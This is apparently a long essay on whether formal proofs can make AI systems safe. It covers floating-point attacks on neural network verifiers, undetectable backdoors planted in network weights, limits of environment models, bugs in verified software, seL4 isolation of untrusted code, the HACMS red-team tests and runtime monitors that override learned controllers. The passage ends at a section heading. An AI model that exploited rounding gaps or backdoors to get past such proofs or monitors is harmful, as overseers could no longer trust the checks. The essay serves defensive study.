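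Honesty is harder still to define. The same sentence, "the door is locked", is honest from a speaker who believes it and a lie from one who believes the opposite, so a specification that refers only to a model's inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two cases. It would also have to identify what the model believes from its internal numbers, and researchers have no agreed definition of belief in those terms. Developers could train a second network to judge honesty and prove that the model's outputs always pass, but the second network would have no specification either. Engineers can include such a component in a larger proof by making an assumption about its errors, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

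### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even with a good specification, most of these proofs describe a slightly different function from the one that runs, because they treat weights and sums as exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds at every step. Verifiers usually round in their own calculations too. Reluplex, for example, used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result.

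Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic to find inputs that broke robustness claims a verifier had proved over real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the arithmetic operations used where they run. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

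For example, suppose such a network runs on a machine that keeps three significant digits, and one unit computes s = 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100. The exact answer is 0.8, but the machine, working from left to right, gets 0 because 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 each time. The next unit computes ReLU(0.5 − s), which is 0 in exact arithmetic but 0.5 on the machine. If its output is then multiplied by a very large weight, this second unit overrides the rest of the deployed network, although a proof over real numbers would show that it has no effect.

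One remedy is to prove a margin large enough to absorb rounding errors. If rounding changes each score by at most e, and a proof over real numbers shows that the winning score is always ahead by more than 2e, the deployed network gives the same answer. Standard error analysis gives a bound on e that holds for any order of addition. For a sum of 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 0.006% of the total of their absolute values. In 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the same formula gives a bound of 95%, which is too loose to be useful. Errors from early layers also grow as they pass through later ones. Szász and colleagues argue that reliable bounds on the deployed output take significantly more computation than bounds on the exact one.

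Other researchers are working on proofs that account for the floating-point arithmetic networks run in. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general software verifiers to the code of neural networks. One of its examples is SoftSign, a function used in some networks, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that relied on this property would not hold for the network as it runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic in robustness proofs based on a limit on how quickly a network's output can change.

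Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Its organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke a requirement's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could "refute" it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026 they ran each counterexample on a fixed version of one program and applied the input limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on that program. Some groups have built fixed-order operations for repeatable training. These would reduce the problem because a verifier would have only one sequence of roundings to consider.

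### Are weights too complex to reason about?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a very small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. His second point is too strong when a proof leaves enough room for rounding error, but the attacks on verifiers show that such error can make a proof's conclusions wrong.

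His point about scale fits the evidence on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates bounds on the outputs of GPT-2 to show that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers inside the model change slightly. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million weights. The method multiplies its estimated bounds by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 sometimes gave bounds that were too narrow. With a factor of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but at one level of change the method could certify only 40% of the 50 GPT-2 samples. These bounds are not proofs, because the safety factor was chosen by testing.

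One reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that developers can design networks to be verified. Difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. A tool called Relusplitter demonstrates this in reverse: it rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but is harder to verify, by increasing the number of units whose state is uncertain. Training can push in the helpful direction by calculating the network's possible outputs for a whole box of inputs and penalising it if any of them would be wrong. This works, but it costs accuracy. Image classifiers trained in this way, for a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show how much:

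| Largest change to each pixel value (scale of 0 to 255) | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for all allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Verification can remain slow even after such training. For six networks of this type, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Another reply is that a proof can be much shorter if someone understands how the network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers. The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and K = 4 there are about 17 million inputs, and each increase of one in K multiplies the total by 64. Someone who knows which part compares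 the numbers and which part copies the largest to the output can reason about those parts separately, without trying every combination.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. This minimum holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it can then be too low to be useful. Gross and his co-authors compared proofs based on different amounts of understanding of the network. With more understanding, they could write proofs that took less computation, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. The quality of the guarantee is therefore also a measure of how well the explanation describes the network.

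Gross and colleagues identified "structureless errors" as the main obstacle. A trained network follows its main mechanism only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use. A worst-case proof must assume that all these deviations are harmful at once, and allowing for their combined effect weakens the guarantee. The researchers suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee. Their networks had one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models use. The task, finding the largest of several numbers, also had a perfect specification because everyone agrees on the right answer.

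Trying to understand the weights may also fail if the developer is dishonest. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some kinds of network a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.

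## Can the environment be modelled well enough for the proof to mean anything?

The proofs that aircraft networks never cause a near-collision hold only if the intruder flies level and the equations of motion are right. Every proof about what an agent does in the world rests on assumptions like these, which together make up the environment model.

For the warehouse robot, let C be the controller, M the environment model, W the warehouse itself and S the set of acceptable behaviours. A verifier can prove that

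behaviours(C in M) ⊆ S.

The robot's owner wants to know that behaviours(C in W) ⊆ S. This follows from the proof if

behaviours(C in W) ⊆ behaviours(C in M),

which means that whatever can happen in the warehouse can also happen in the model.

This condition can't be proved as another link in the refinement chain, because a refinement proof compares two mathematical descriptions and the warehouse is a physical place. Engineers could write a more detailed model M′ and prove that it refines M, but the same question would then arise about M′. However many models they add, the last one must be compared with the warehouse itself, and only measurement can support that comparison. Observations can never prove the condition, although a single one can refute it, so the environment model is always an assumption of the proof.

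The model doesn't have to be exact, though, as long as it allows for everything relevant that the floor might do. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and stops by locking its wheels. If the floor's coefficient of friction is μ, the robot needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed and g is 9.8 m/s². When the model allows any μ from 0.3 to 0.7, the proof has to cover the worst case, a stopping distance of 0.68 metres. If the real μ is 0.5, the robot stops in 0.41 metres and the proof applies. If someone spills oil and μ falls to 0.05, the robot needs 4.1 metres and the proof no longer applies.

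### The dispute of the 1980s

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith concluded that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. The program did what its designers' model of the sky required, but that model did not include the moon.

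Smith drew the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Program verification concerns the relation between the first two, and he argued that nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. In his example, a program must find numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the specification then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

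Simulation doesn't show whether the model matches the world either, since a simulator uses the same kind of model. Smith thought that only using a system in its real setting tests the model against the world, and nobody could try out a missile defence system that way.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs running on machines, which are physical causes and effects. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Taken literally, this is too strong. Any real program provably meets a specification that permits everything, as Peter Ladkin points out in *Fetzer* (2019), though such a proof has no practical use.

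In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues replied that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They knew of nobody in the field who had claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware, and said that many technical papers drew the limits of proof carefully. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed such a guarantee. Hoare's best-known statement on the subject is that people can, in principle, work out all the consequences of running a program by pure deduction from its text.

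The logician Jon Barwise (1989) took a middle position in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treating a proof about a program as applied mathematics, like a calculation of a satellite's orbit, and only as good as the model it uses. A reader pointed out that Barwise had left four words out when quoting Hoare's statement, which was about the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring the words doesn't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right that there can be no proof if it means the surroundings, but a proof is possible if it means the model, though its value depends on how well the model fits.

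By the end of the exchange, most participants agreed that proofs hold relative to a model, which left the empirical question of how good the models are. Three of Fetzer's critics argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and the record of seL4 supports them. Barwise agreed that models of computers are better than average, but thought the environment and the users far harder to model. He noted that many faults in working programs come from situations and uses that nobody anticipated. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later came close to Smith's view. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

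### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson revived the argument in 2024 as a case against guaranteed-safe AI. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that part of the landing computer's design was free of internal errors. The rover landed successfully on Mars in 2021, but Dickson points out that the proof didn't cover the landing. It didn't describe the Martian atmosphere or rule out a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to programming. If verification removed all of the programming risk and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from about 50% to 40%.

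He sees the same pattern in self-driving cars. Their developers have plenty of money and strong reasons to want guarantees, and they use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. A car's model of the road is an approximation, and its sensors detect only part of what is there.

Dickson next objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A chatbot's effects may be even harder to predict. A true sentence can inform one reader and mislead another who sees it out of context, and the developer can't know where readers will post it.

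Even a perfect model must be given the state of the world at the start. Researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct its errors by hand.

His last objection is that a proof might describe a different machine from the one in use. If a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof, the buyer must know that its circuits match the ones in the proof and that nobody has added a back door. Checking this could mean taking the machine apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on.

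These objections differ in strength. The last is a practical problem with partial solutions. A user can compare a fingerprint of the software with a published one, and a cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from particular weights. For hardware, Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase their secret keys if tampered with. Such a sensor can show that nobody has opened it since it left the factory, but the buyer still has to trust the manufacturer. Machines also wear out, so a proof about a robot with new brakes stops applying as the brakes age, unless the model allows for the wear or someone keeps measuring it.

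The model has to include what the world can do, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen, so full simulation is unnecessary. For example, we can put a lower limit on a floor's friction without simulating each molecule. For viruses, however, nobody knows how to write a model that is both broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. A model that allowed for every harm an unfamiliar sequence might do would rule out all unfamiliar sequences, including new medicines.

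### What physics can supply

Steve Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks engineers rarely prove things about physical systems because proofs have taken a lot of work and attackers have been weak, and both are changing. People can also design new machines to be easy to verify instead of verifying the ones that already exist.

He also rejected the claim that the sciences lack complete rules. According to the physicist Sean Carroll, known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and the gaps concern subjects such as black holes and the early universe. Engineers have their own models of fluids, materials and circuits, and researchers are starting to write these down in proof assistants.

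Omohundro's best example shows that a proof can do without simulation. A weight on a spring has energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is its mass, v its speed, x its distance from rest and k the stiffness of the spring. If nothing adds energy, E stays the same, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and 2 joules of energy, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point for ever. Nobody has to calculate where it will be next Tuesday.

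The bound holds only if nothing adds energy, and the laws of physics don't rule out a passer-by kicking the weight and making it swing further. The limits on the robot have the same weakness. The laws of physics relate friction to stopping distance, but we can't derive from them whether there is oil on the warehouse floor this morning. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough, according to a footnote in the 2024 framework paper, because safety also depends on starting conditions that people must infer from data.

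In the discussion under Dickson's article, one commenter argued that engineers use a different approximation for each job and adjust it to fit measurements, rather than deriving their models from fundamental physics. Nobody has used particle physics alone to calculate how water freezes under pressure. Another commenter defended Omohundro's view of the physics in detail, but added that they probably shared the doubts about verification.

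An agent that works on computers instead of in a warehouse doesn't require a model of friction or biology, but its surroundings can still be too large to model. A third commenter imagined proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server by sending it a series of innocent requests. The proof would need a model of every server the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. A server's owner can much more easily prove that the server withstands any series of requests, since that requires a model of only one server and no assumptions about who is calling. Omohundro himself emphasizes protecting infrastructure in this way.

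### Has the problem only moved?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the 2024 framework only moves the problem, because part of reality is unknown. For example, biologists recently found RNA in the human gut whose function nobody understands, and a model can't include a danger its builders have never heard of. He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

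Verification always shifts the problem from checking a system to checking the specification and assumptions behind the proof. The seL4 proof was worthwhile because people can check these more easily than the code. An environment model is likewise worthwhile only if its assumptions are easier to check than the claim it helps prove. A claim such as "the robot will be safe" is hard to check, but someone with a force gauge can check "friction is at least 0.3" in an afternoon. No comparable instrument exists for checking a claim about how a chatbot's readers will behave.

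Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and made several replies.

One proposal is to include uncertainty in the model, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This works for known quantities with unknown values, such as the friction of a floor. Widening the friction range to include oil restores the proof, but the robot must then always keep 4.1 metres clear. It doesn't help with something the modellers never thought of. For example, a radar model that allowed for wide uncertainty about the speed and number of missiles would still have left out the moon.

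People are hard to predict, so the paper proposes to model each person as a set of possible behaviours, with no estimate of which are likely. The verifier must show that the system is safe whatever the person does within that set. For the robot, the set might contain every path a person can take at up to 2 metres per second. On the worst floor in the original range, the robot takes 0.68 seconds to stop. A person can cover 1.36 metres in that time, so the robot must start braking when someone is 2.04 metres away. If people may also run at 8 metres per second, the distance grows to 6.1 metres, and the robot will hardly move in a busy aisle. Someone can also walk into a robot that has already stopped, so the specification must require that the robot is never moving when it touches a person.

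The method works here because bodies have a top speed, but there is no comparable limit on what people might do after reading a message. If the set includes everything a reader could conceivably do, it will include a harmful response to almost every message, and the verifier must reject all of those messages. Shrinking the set would require a reliable theory of how people respond to what they read.

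Another reply is that the AI systems people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could do only if the world can be modelled accurately. But a defender needs a more complete model than an attacker, just as a homeowner needs to know about every unlocked window and a burglar about only one. An AI can also correct its plan as it goes along, while a proof has to hold in advance. And a model that exists only in the weights of a dangerous AI is no use to people who need to audit it.

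Every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and an environment model makes them explicit. A company that tests its robot for a year and then sells it assumes that next year will resemble the last one. Resting on assumptions is therefore not a reason to reject proof, but that doesn't show that a proof is worth doing. Testing in a real warehouse exposes the robot to things that no one thought to write down, including oil and forklifts, while a proof covers rare combinations of events that a year of testing may miss. A developer needs both, and should use testing to look in particular for events that the model rules out.

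### How often can the model be wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. Suppose someone has proved that an agent meets its specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The agent should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.37. With e = 0.000001, it is 0.999. A robot that makes ten decisions a second gets through 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, so an eight-hour shift is a better test:

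| Chance of model error per step | Guarantee for 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | Guarantee for 288,000 steps (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.99999 | 0.997 |

These are minimum figures, and the true probability of safety may be much higher, since most errors in a model cause no harm. The formula also requires e to be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If e limits that chance only without this condition, the risks add up as they do for repeated updates to an agent, and the guaranteed probability of safety is only 1 − ne.

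Finding a value for e is the hard part. To guarantee 99% for one shift, e must be about one in 29 million. As with rare failures of a network, establishing this by observation takes a long error-free trial, here about five months of driving day and night for 99% confidence. Errors in a model also tend to come in clusters. If the model leaves out forklifts, and forklifts come only on delivery days, the model is right for hundreds of thousands of steps in a row and then wrong for a whole afternoon. A trial that missed the deliveries would give a very low value for e without revealing these errors.

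The agent's own behaviour can also change e. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier driving. Warehouse workers who learn that the robot always stops may begin to step in front of it. As an agent comes into wider use, its surroundings become less like those in which e was measured. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will occur.

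Against an adversary, e hardly has a meaning, because an attacker who knows that the model fails on oily floors can pour oil on the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument against safety testing, since an opponent may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The same argument applies to their own formula if the value of e comes from observation. To avoid the problem, the model has to include everything the attacker could do. Cryptographers took this approach after Rivest's attack on Rabin's scheme, when they changed their model to let attackers ask for decryptions. This is feasible when attackers can only send messages to a computer, but much harder when they can touch the floor, the sensors and the people.

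For self-driving cars, the paper proposes checking the model's assumptions while the car is on the road and switching to a backup system when they fail. The backup has a weaker guarantee but relies on weaker assumptions. With this check in place, e has to measure only the errors that the check misses or catches too late. If the model fails at one step in a thousand and the check catches 99% of failures in time, e falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.99. But the check can detect only what its sensors measure, and a robot's sensors can detect wheel slip only once the robot is already on the oil.

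### Where verified software has failed

Such assumptions have failed in verified software, even in surroundings far simpler than a warehouse. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which run on several computers that coordinate over a network. Each has a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees.

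The location of the bugs matters more than their number. José Miguel Faria quoted the relevant passage in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a 2017 message to a mailing list on system safety. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools that support verification, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but found none, although such errors are common in unverified systems. Lecture notes from MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether a request may take effect more than once.

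In the same mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones objected that a comparison with unverified systems isn't fair, because the effort that went into the proofs could have gone into other ways of finding bugs. That is a good argument about the best use of effort, but it doesn't change the finding that the proofs held and the assumptions around them failed.

Reports from 2026 follow the same pattern. kirancodes.me describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression library with proofs in Lean. According to jmason.ie (2026), the tester used Claude to help exercise the code, and 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application itself. The runs did expose two other bugs. One was in the code that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems. This code reserved as much memory as the file specified without checking the size, so a malicious file could crash the program.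 The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. All the proofs assumed that this code was correct.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), also reports that a formal specification in one of the libraries had a wrong rounding constant, so code that matched it would compute the wrong function. The company is in a public dispute with CE Labs, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

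AI agents are making this problem more pressing because they produce proofs much faster than people can think about the assumptions behind them. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) examines OSS-Verify, a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used an agent to prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries never crash. The agent also found hundreds of bugs. To avoid writing specifications by hand, the project reused fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers had already written to test their libraries with random data. The harness serves as the environment, since it determines which of the library's functions are called and in what order.

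Lim and colleagues show what can go wrong, using a library of three functions that open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The harness, which models the library's environment in the proof, opens a stream, makes one read request for 64 bytes, and closes it. The proof correctly establishes that this never crashes for any input up to 64 megabytes. But the read function wrongly limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the part that remains. If a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is normal, but the proof misses the bug because the harness reads only once.

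A harness that calls the functions in any order would be too permissive. It might read from a stream it had already closed, causing a crash that was the caller's fault. Lim and colleagues therefore use AI agents to work out the rules of proper use from each library's code and documentation, and then build a harness that tries every sequence the rules allow. For 29 libraries, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the available functions on average, compared with 22.1% for the old ones.

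The wider environment makes the proofs harder. A prover could follow the old harness's one fixed series of calls, but the new harness requires an invariant that holds after any number of calls, such as "the current position is never beyond the end of the stream". The buggy function breaks this invariant, so attempting the proof would reveal the error. Lim and colleagues haven't proved their harnesses correct, but have published them as a challenge for others.

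They also had to check by hand that each harness matched the library's documentation, since a mismatch would again produce a correct proof about the wrong environment. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large for anyone to review properly. A warehouse has no documentation that lists what people are allowed to do in it, and people wouldn't necessarily follow such a list if one existed.

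## What does a chain assure when it ends in an unspecified learned component?

Suppose engineers have verified the warehouse robot's processor, operating system and motor software, and have an environment model they trust, but nobody can specify what the steering network should do. The proofs about the rest of the robot still assure exactly those properties that hold whatever the network does.

Write K for the verified part of the system, L for the learned component and S for the set of acceptable behaviours. A proof that uses no facts about L establishes that

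behaviours(K with X) ⊆ S, for every component X that could take L's place.

If a proof shows that the robot satisfies its specification S with every component that could take the place of the learned component L, then the robot satisfies S with L. But if even one such component X would make the robot violate S, no proof that ignores the contents of L can succeed, because the same proof would apply to X, and its conclusion would be false.

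This is still a refinement chain. Let U be the most permissive description of a component, which allows any output at any time. Every component refines U, so that link is trivial. The link from "K with U" to S is harder to prove, because K has to keep the system within S whatever output arrives. The proof of that link still holds when developers retrain or replace the network.

U covers only the outputs that pass through the component's official connections. A program that could overwrite the motor driver's memory would have effects that no list of outputs includes. K must first rule this out, and operating-system kernels already prevent such overwrites by ordinary programs.

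### Untrusted programs on a verified kernel

The security theorems about seL4 hold for arbitrary programs. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues start from a policy, a graph whose nodes are groups of programs and memory and whose edges are rights such as "read", "write" and "send". The integrity theorem establishes that, during each call to the kernel, the calling program changes only what the policy allows it to change. A companion theorem, authority confinement, establishes that no program can acquire rights beyond those in the policy. Neither theorem refers to the program's code, so engineers can limit the effects of a Linux system whose millions of lines nobody could verify.

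Sewell and his co-authors illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. No information may pass between the networks. The router inside the device is a large, untrusted copy of Linux. A small manager program gives it access to only one network, and when the user switches networks, the manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one. The manager can reach both networks, so the integrity theorem doesn't restrict it enough, and engineers must verify its code. They don't have to verify the router's code, because the policy and the theorem are enough.

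The method requires the policy to treat two programs as a single unit if one has complete control over the other or can give it new rights. It also requires somebody to set up the rights correctly when the machine starts. Sewell and colleagues left that step for later, and some configurations of seL4 now include a program that does it and provably matches a written description.

*seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves confidentiality even if all the programs on the machine are malicious, work together and have the code and configuration of the whole system. They still can't obtain the contents of a partition that is closed to them, except through timing. To provide this guarantee, the system gives each partition fixed time slices, so that one partition's activity doesn't affect when another runs. It also prevents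 devices from interrupting a partition, so the partition's drivers must keep checking for new data.

A neural network can replace the untrusted router. But the integrity theorem limits only where a component can write, not what it writes there. If the robot's network has the right to send commands to the motors, the theorem allows any command.

### The HACMS aircraft

The US military research agency DARPA tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the design. The researchers worked first on a hobbyist's quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. At each stage, a "Red Team" of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the aircraft, with all the source code and documents. The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

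Before the work began, the Red Team could take control of the quadcopter in flight. It also reached the helicopter's flight-control computer, according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. After they proved that the new software had no memory errors of the kind hackers exploit and ignored any message without valid credentials, the Red Team failed to break in.

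The next test matters more for learned components. The researchers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and divided it into two partitions, one for the verified code and one for Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images. This time the Red Team started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights, so it could run any code there. After six weeks it had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted either aircraft. In one test it attacked during a quadcopter flight and destroyed the vision program, but every function needed for flight kept working. DARPA repeated the experiment on Little Bird in the air, and the two test pilots aboard noticed no difference in how it flew.

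The six weeks of failed attacks add to the proof because they tested what it assumes, such as a correct configuration. On their own, they would be weak evidence. But the helicopter didn't need the camera to fly. Isolation did not protect the vision program, and if the helicopter had steered by it, the aircraft would have gone off course even with the partition intact.

In the last phase, the researchers added a geofence, a verified program that overrides all other software when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. seL4 protects this program from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera module could take Little Bird outside that area. The geofence restricts what the aircraft does, not just which memory a program can change.

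### Monitors that override a controller

Geofencing is an example of a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each action before or as it takes effect and substitutes a safe one if needed. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a standard design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. The advanced controller stays in control as long as the simple one could recover from any state the next command might lead to. The check has to cover these later states because a command can be harmless in itself yet leave too little room to stop.

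Shielding applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers calculate the permitted actions in advance from a model with a finite number of states:

1. Start with the set W of all states that are not dangerous.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In every remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the agent inside W, and the shield allows only such actions.

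For example, suppose a robot is moving along a row of squares towards a staircase. At each step it can change its speed by at most one square per step, and then it moves. If it is on the last square before the stairs with a speed of 2, it falls even if it slows to 1, so the first round removes this state. If it is two squares further back with a speed of 3, it can slow to 2 and reach the last square. This state survives the first round, but the second round removes it because the last square at speed 2 is no longer in W. The shield therefore makes the robot slow down earlier, even though nobody wrote a rule about stopping distances.

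### Which properties can a monitor enforce?

A monitor sees the steps that a system has taken so far in a single run. It sees neither the future nor the runs that might have happened instead. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what follows for monitors that halt a program just before it breaks a rule. They can enforce a rule only if:

- the rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs;
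- no later step can repair a violation; and
- every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. One of Schneider's examples is "send no messages after reading a file". A machine with two states can enforce this rule by allowing everything until the program reads a file and blocking messages from then on.

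Confidentiality in general fails the first condition because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the one about files, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing. The rule "Every request eventually gets an answer" fails the third condition because an answer could still come no matter how long a program has waited. Adding a ten-second deadline makes the rule a safety property.

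Even then, a monitor may detect a violation that it can't prevent. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. If a rule requires an answer within ten seconds, a monitor can detect that the time has passed, but it can't stop the clock or produce the answer. Other researchers have shown that a monitor can enforce some rules beyond safety properties if it can hold back actions and insert its own. Such a monitor could ensure that a receipt follows every payment by issuing the receipt itself. This works only when ordinary code can perform the missing action.

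Schneider's monitors are easy to combine. Two of them running on the same program enforce both rules, because halting a program never breaks a safety property. Monitors that substitute actions are harder to combine, because one may substitute braking while another substitutes swerving. Their designers must find a single fallback that satisfies both rules.

### A braking monitor

A vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, a learned controller proposes an acceleration, and a monitor either passes it on or applies full braking.

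At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor adds a margin in the same way as the control envelope for a car closing on the one ahead, but it assumes the hardest possible acceleration, whatever the controller proposes. In the 0.1 seconds before it can act again:

- the vehicle travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres;
- its speed rises to 10.2 m/s; and
- its stopping distance becomes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.404 metres.

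The total is 11.414 metres, which we round up to 11.42. The monitor must brake unless the obstacle is at least that far away. The extra 1.42 metres is needed because we know nothing about the controller. The required distance grows to 17.35 metres if the monitor's cycle is half a second, and to 25.4 metres if it is one second.

The invariant is again that the vehicle can still brake in time:

stopping distance ≤ distance to the obstacle.

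If the invariant holds at the start of a cycle, it also holds at the end. When the monitor passes the command on, the obstacle was at least 11.42 metres away at the start, so it is still at least 10.41 metres away at the end, and the stopping distance is then at most 10.404 metres. When the monitor brakes, each metre travelled reduces both the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance by one metre. The same calculation works at other speeds, with a different threshold for each, so the invariant holds for ever.

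The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands. It therefore holds for a neural network of any size, including one that keeps learning during operation or one that an attacker has substituted for the original. Nobody has to examine the trained weights, so the obstacles to verifying them do not arise.

The proof relies on other facts. The invariant must hold at the start, which it doesn't if a crate falls off a shelf 8 metres ahead. The brakes must achieve 5 m/s² on today's floor. The monitor must run on time, have final control of the brakes and be safe from interference by the network's software. A verified kernel can help guarantee these three conditions. Finally, the distance the monitor compares with 11.42 metres must be the real distance.

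### When a learned camera measures the distance

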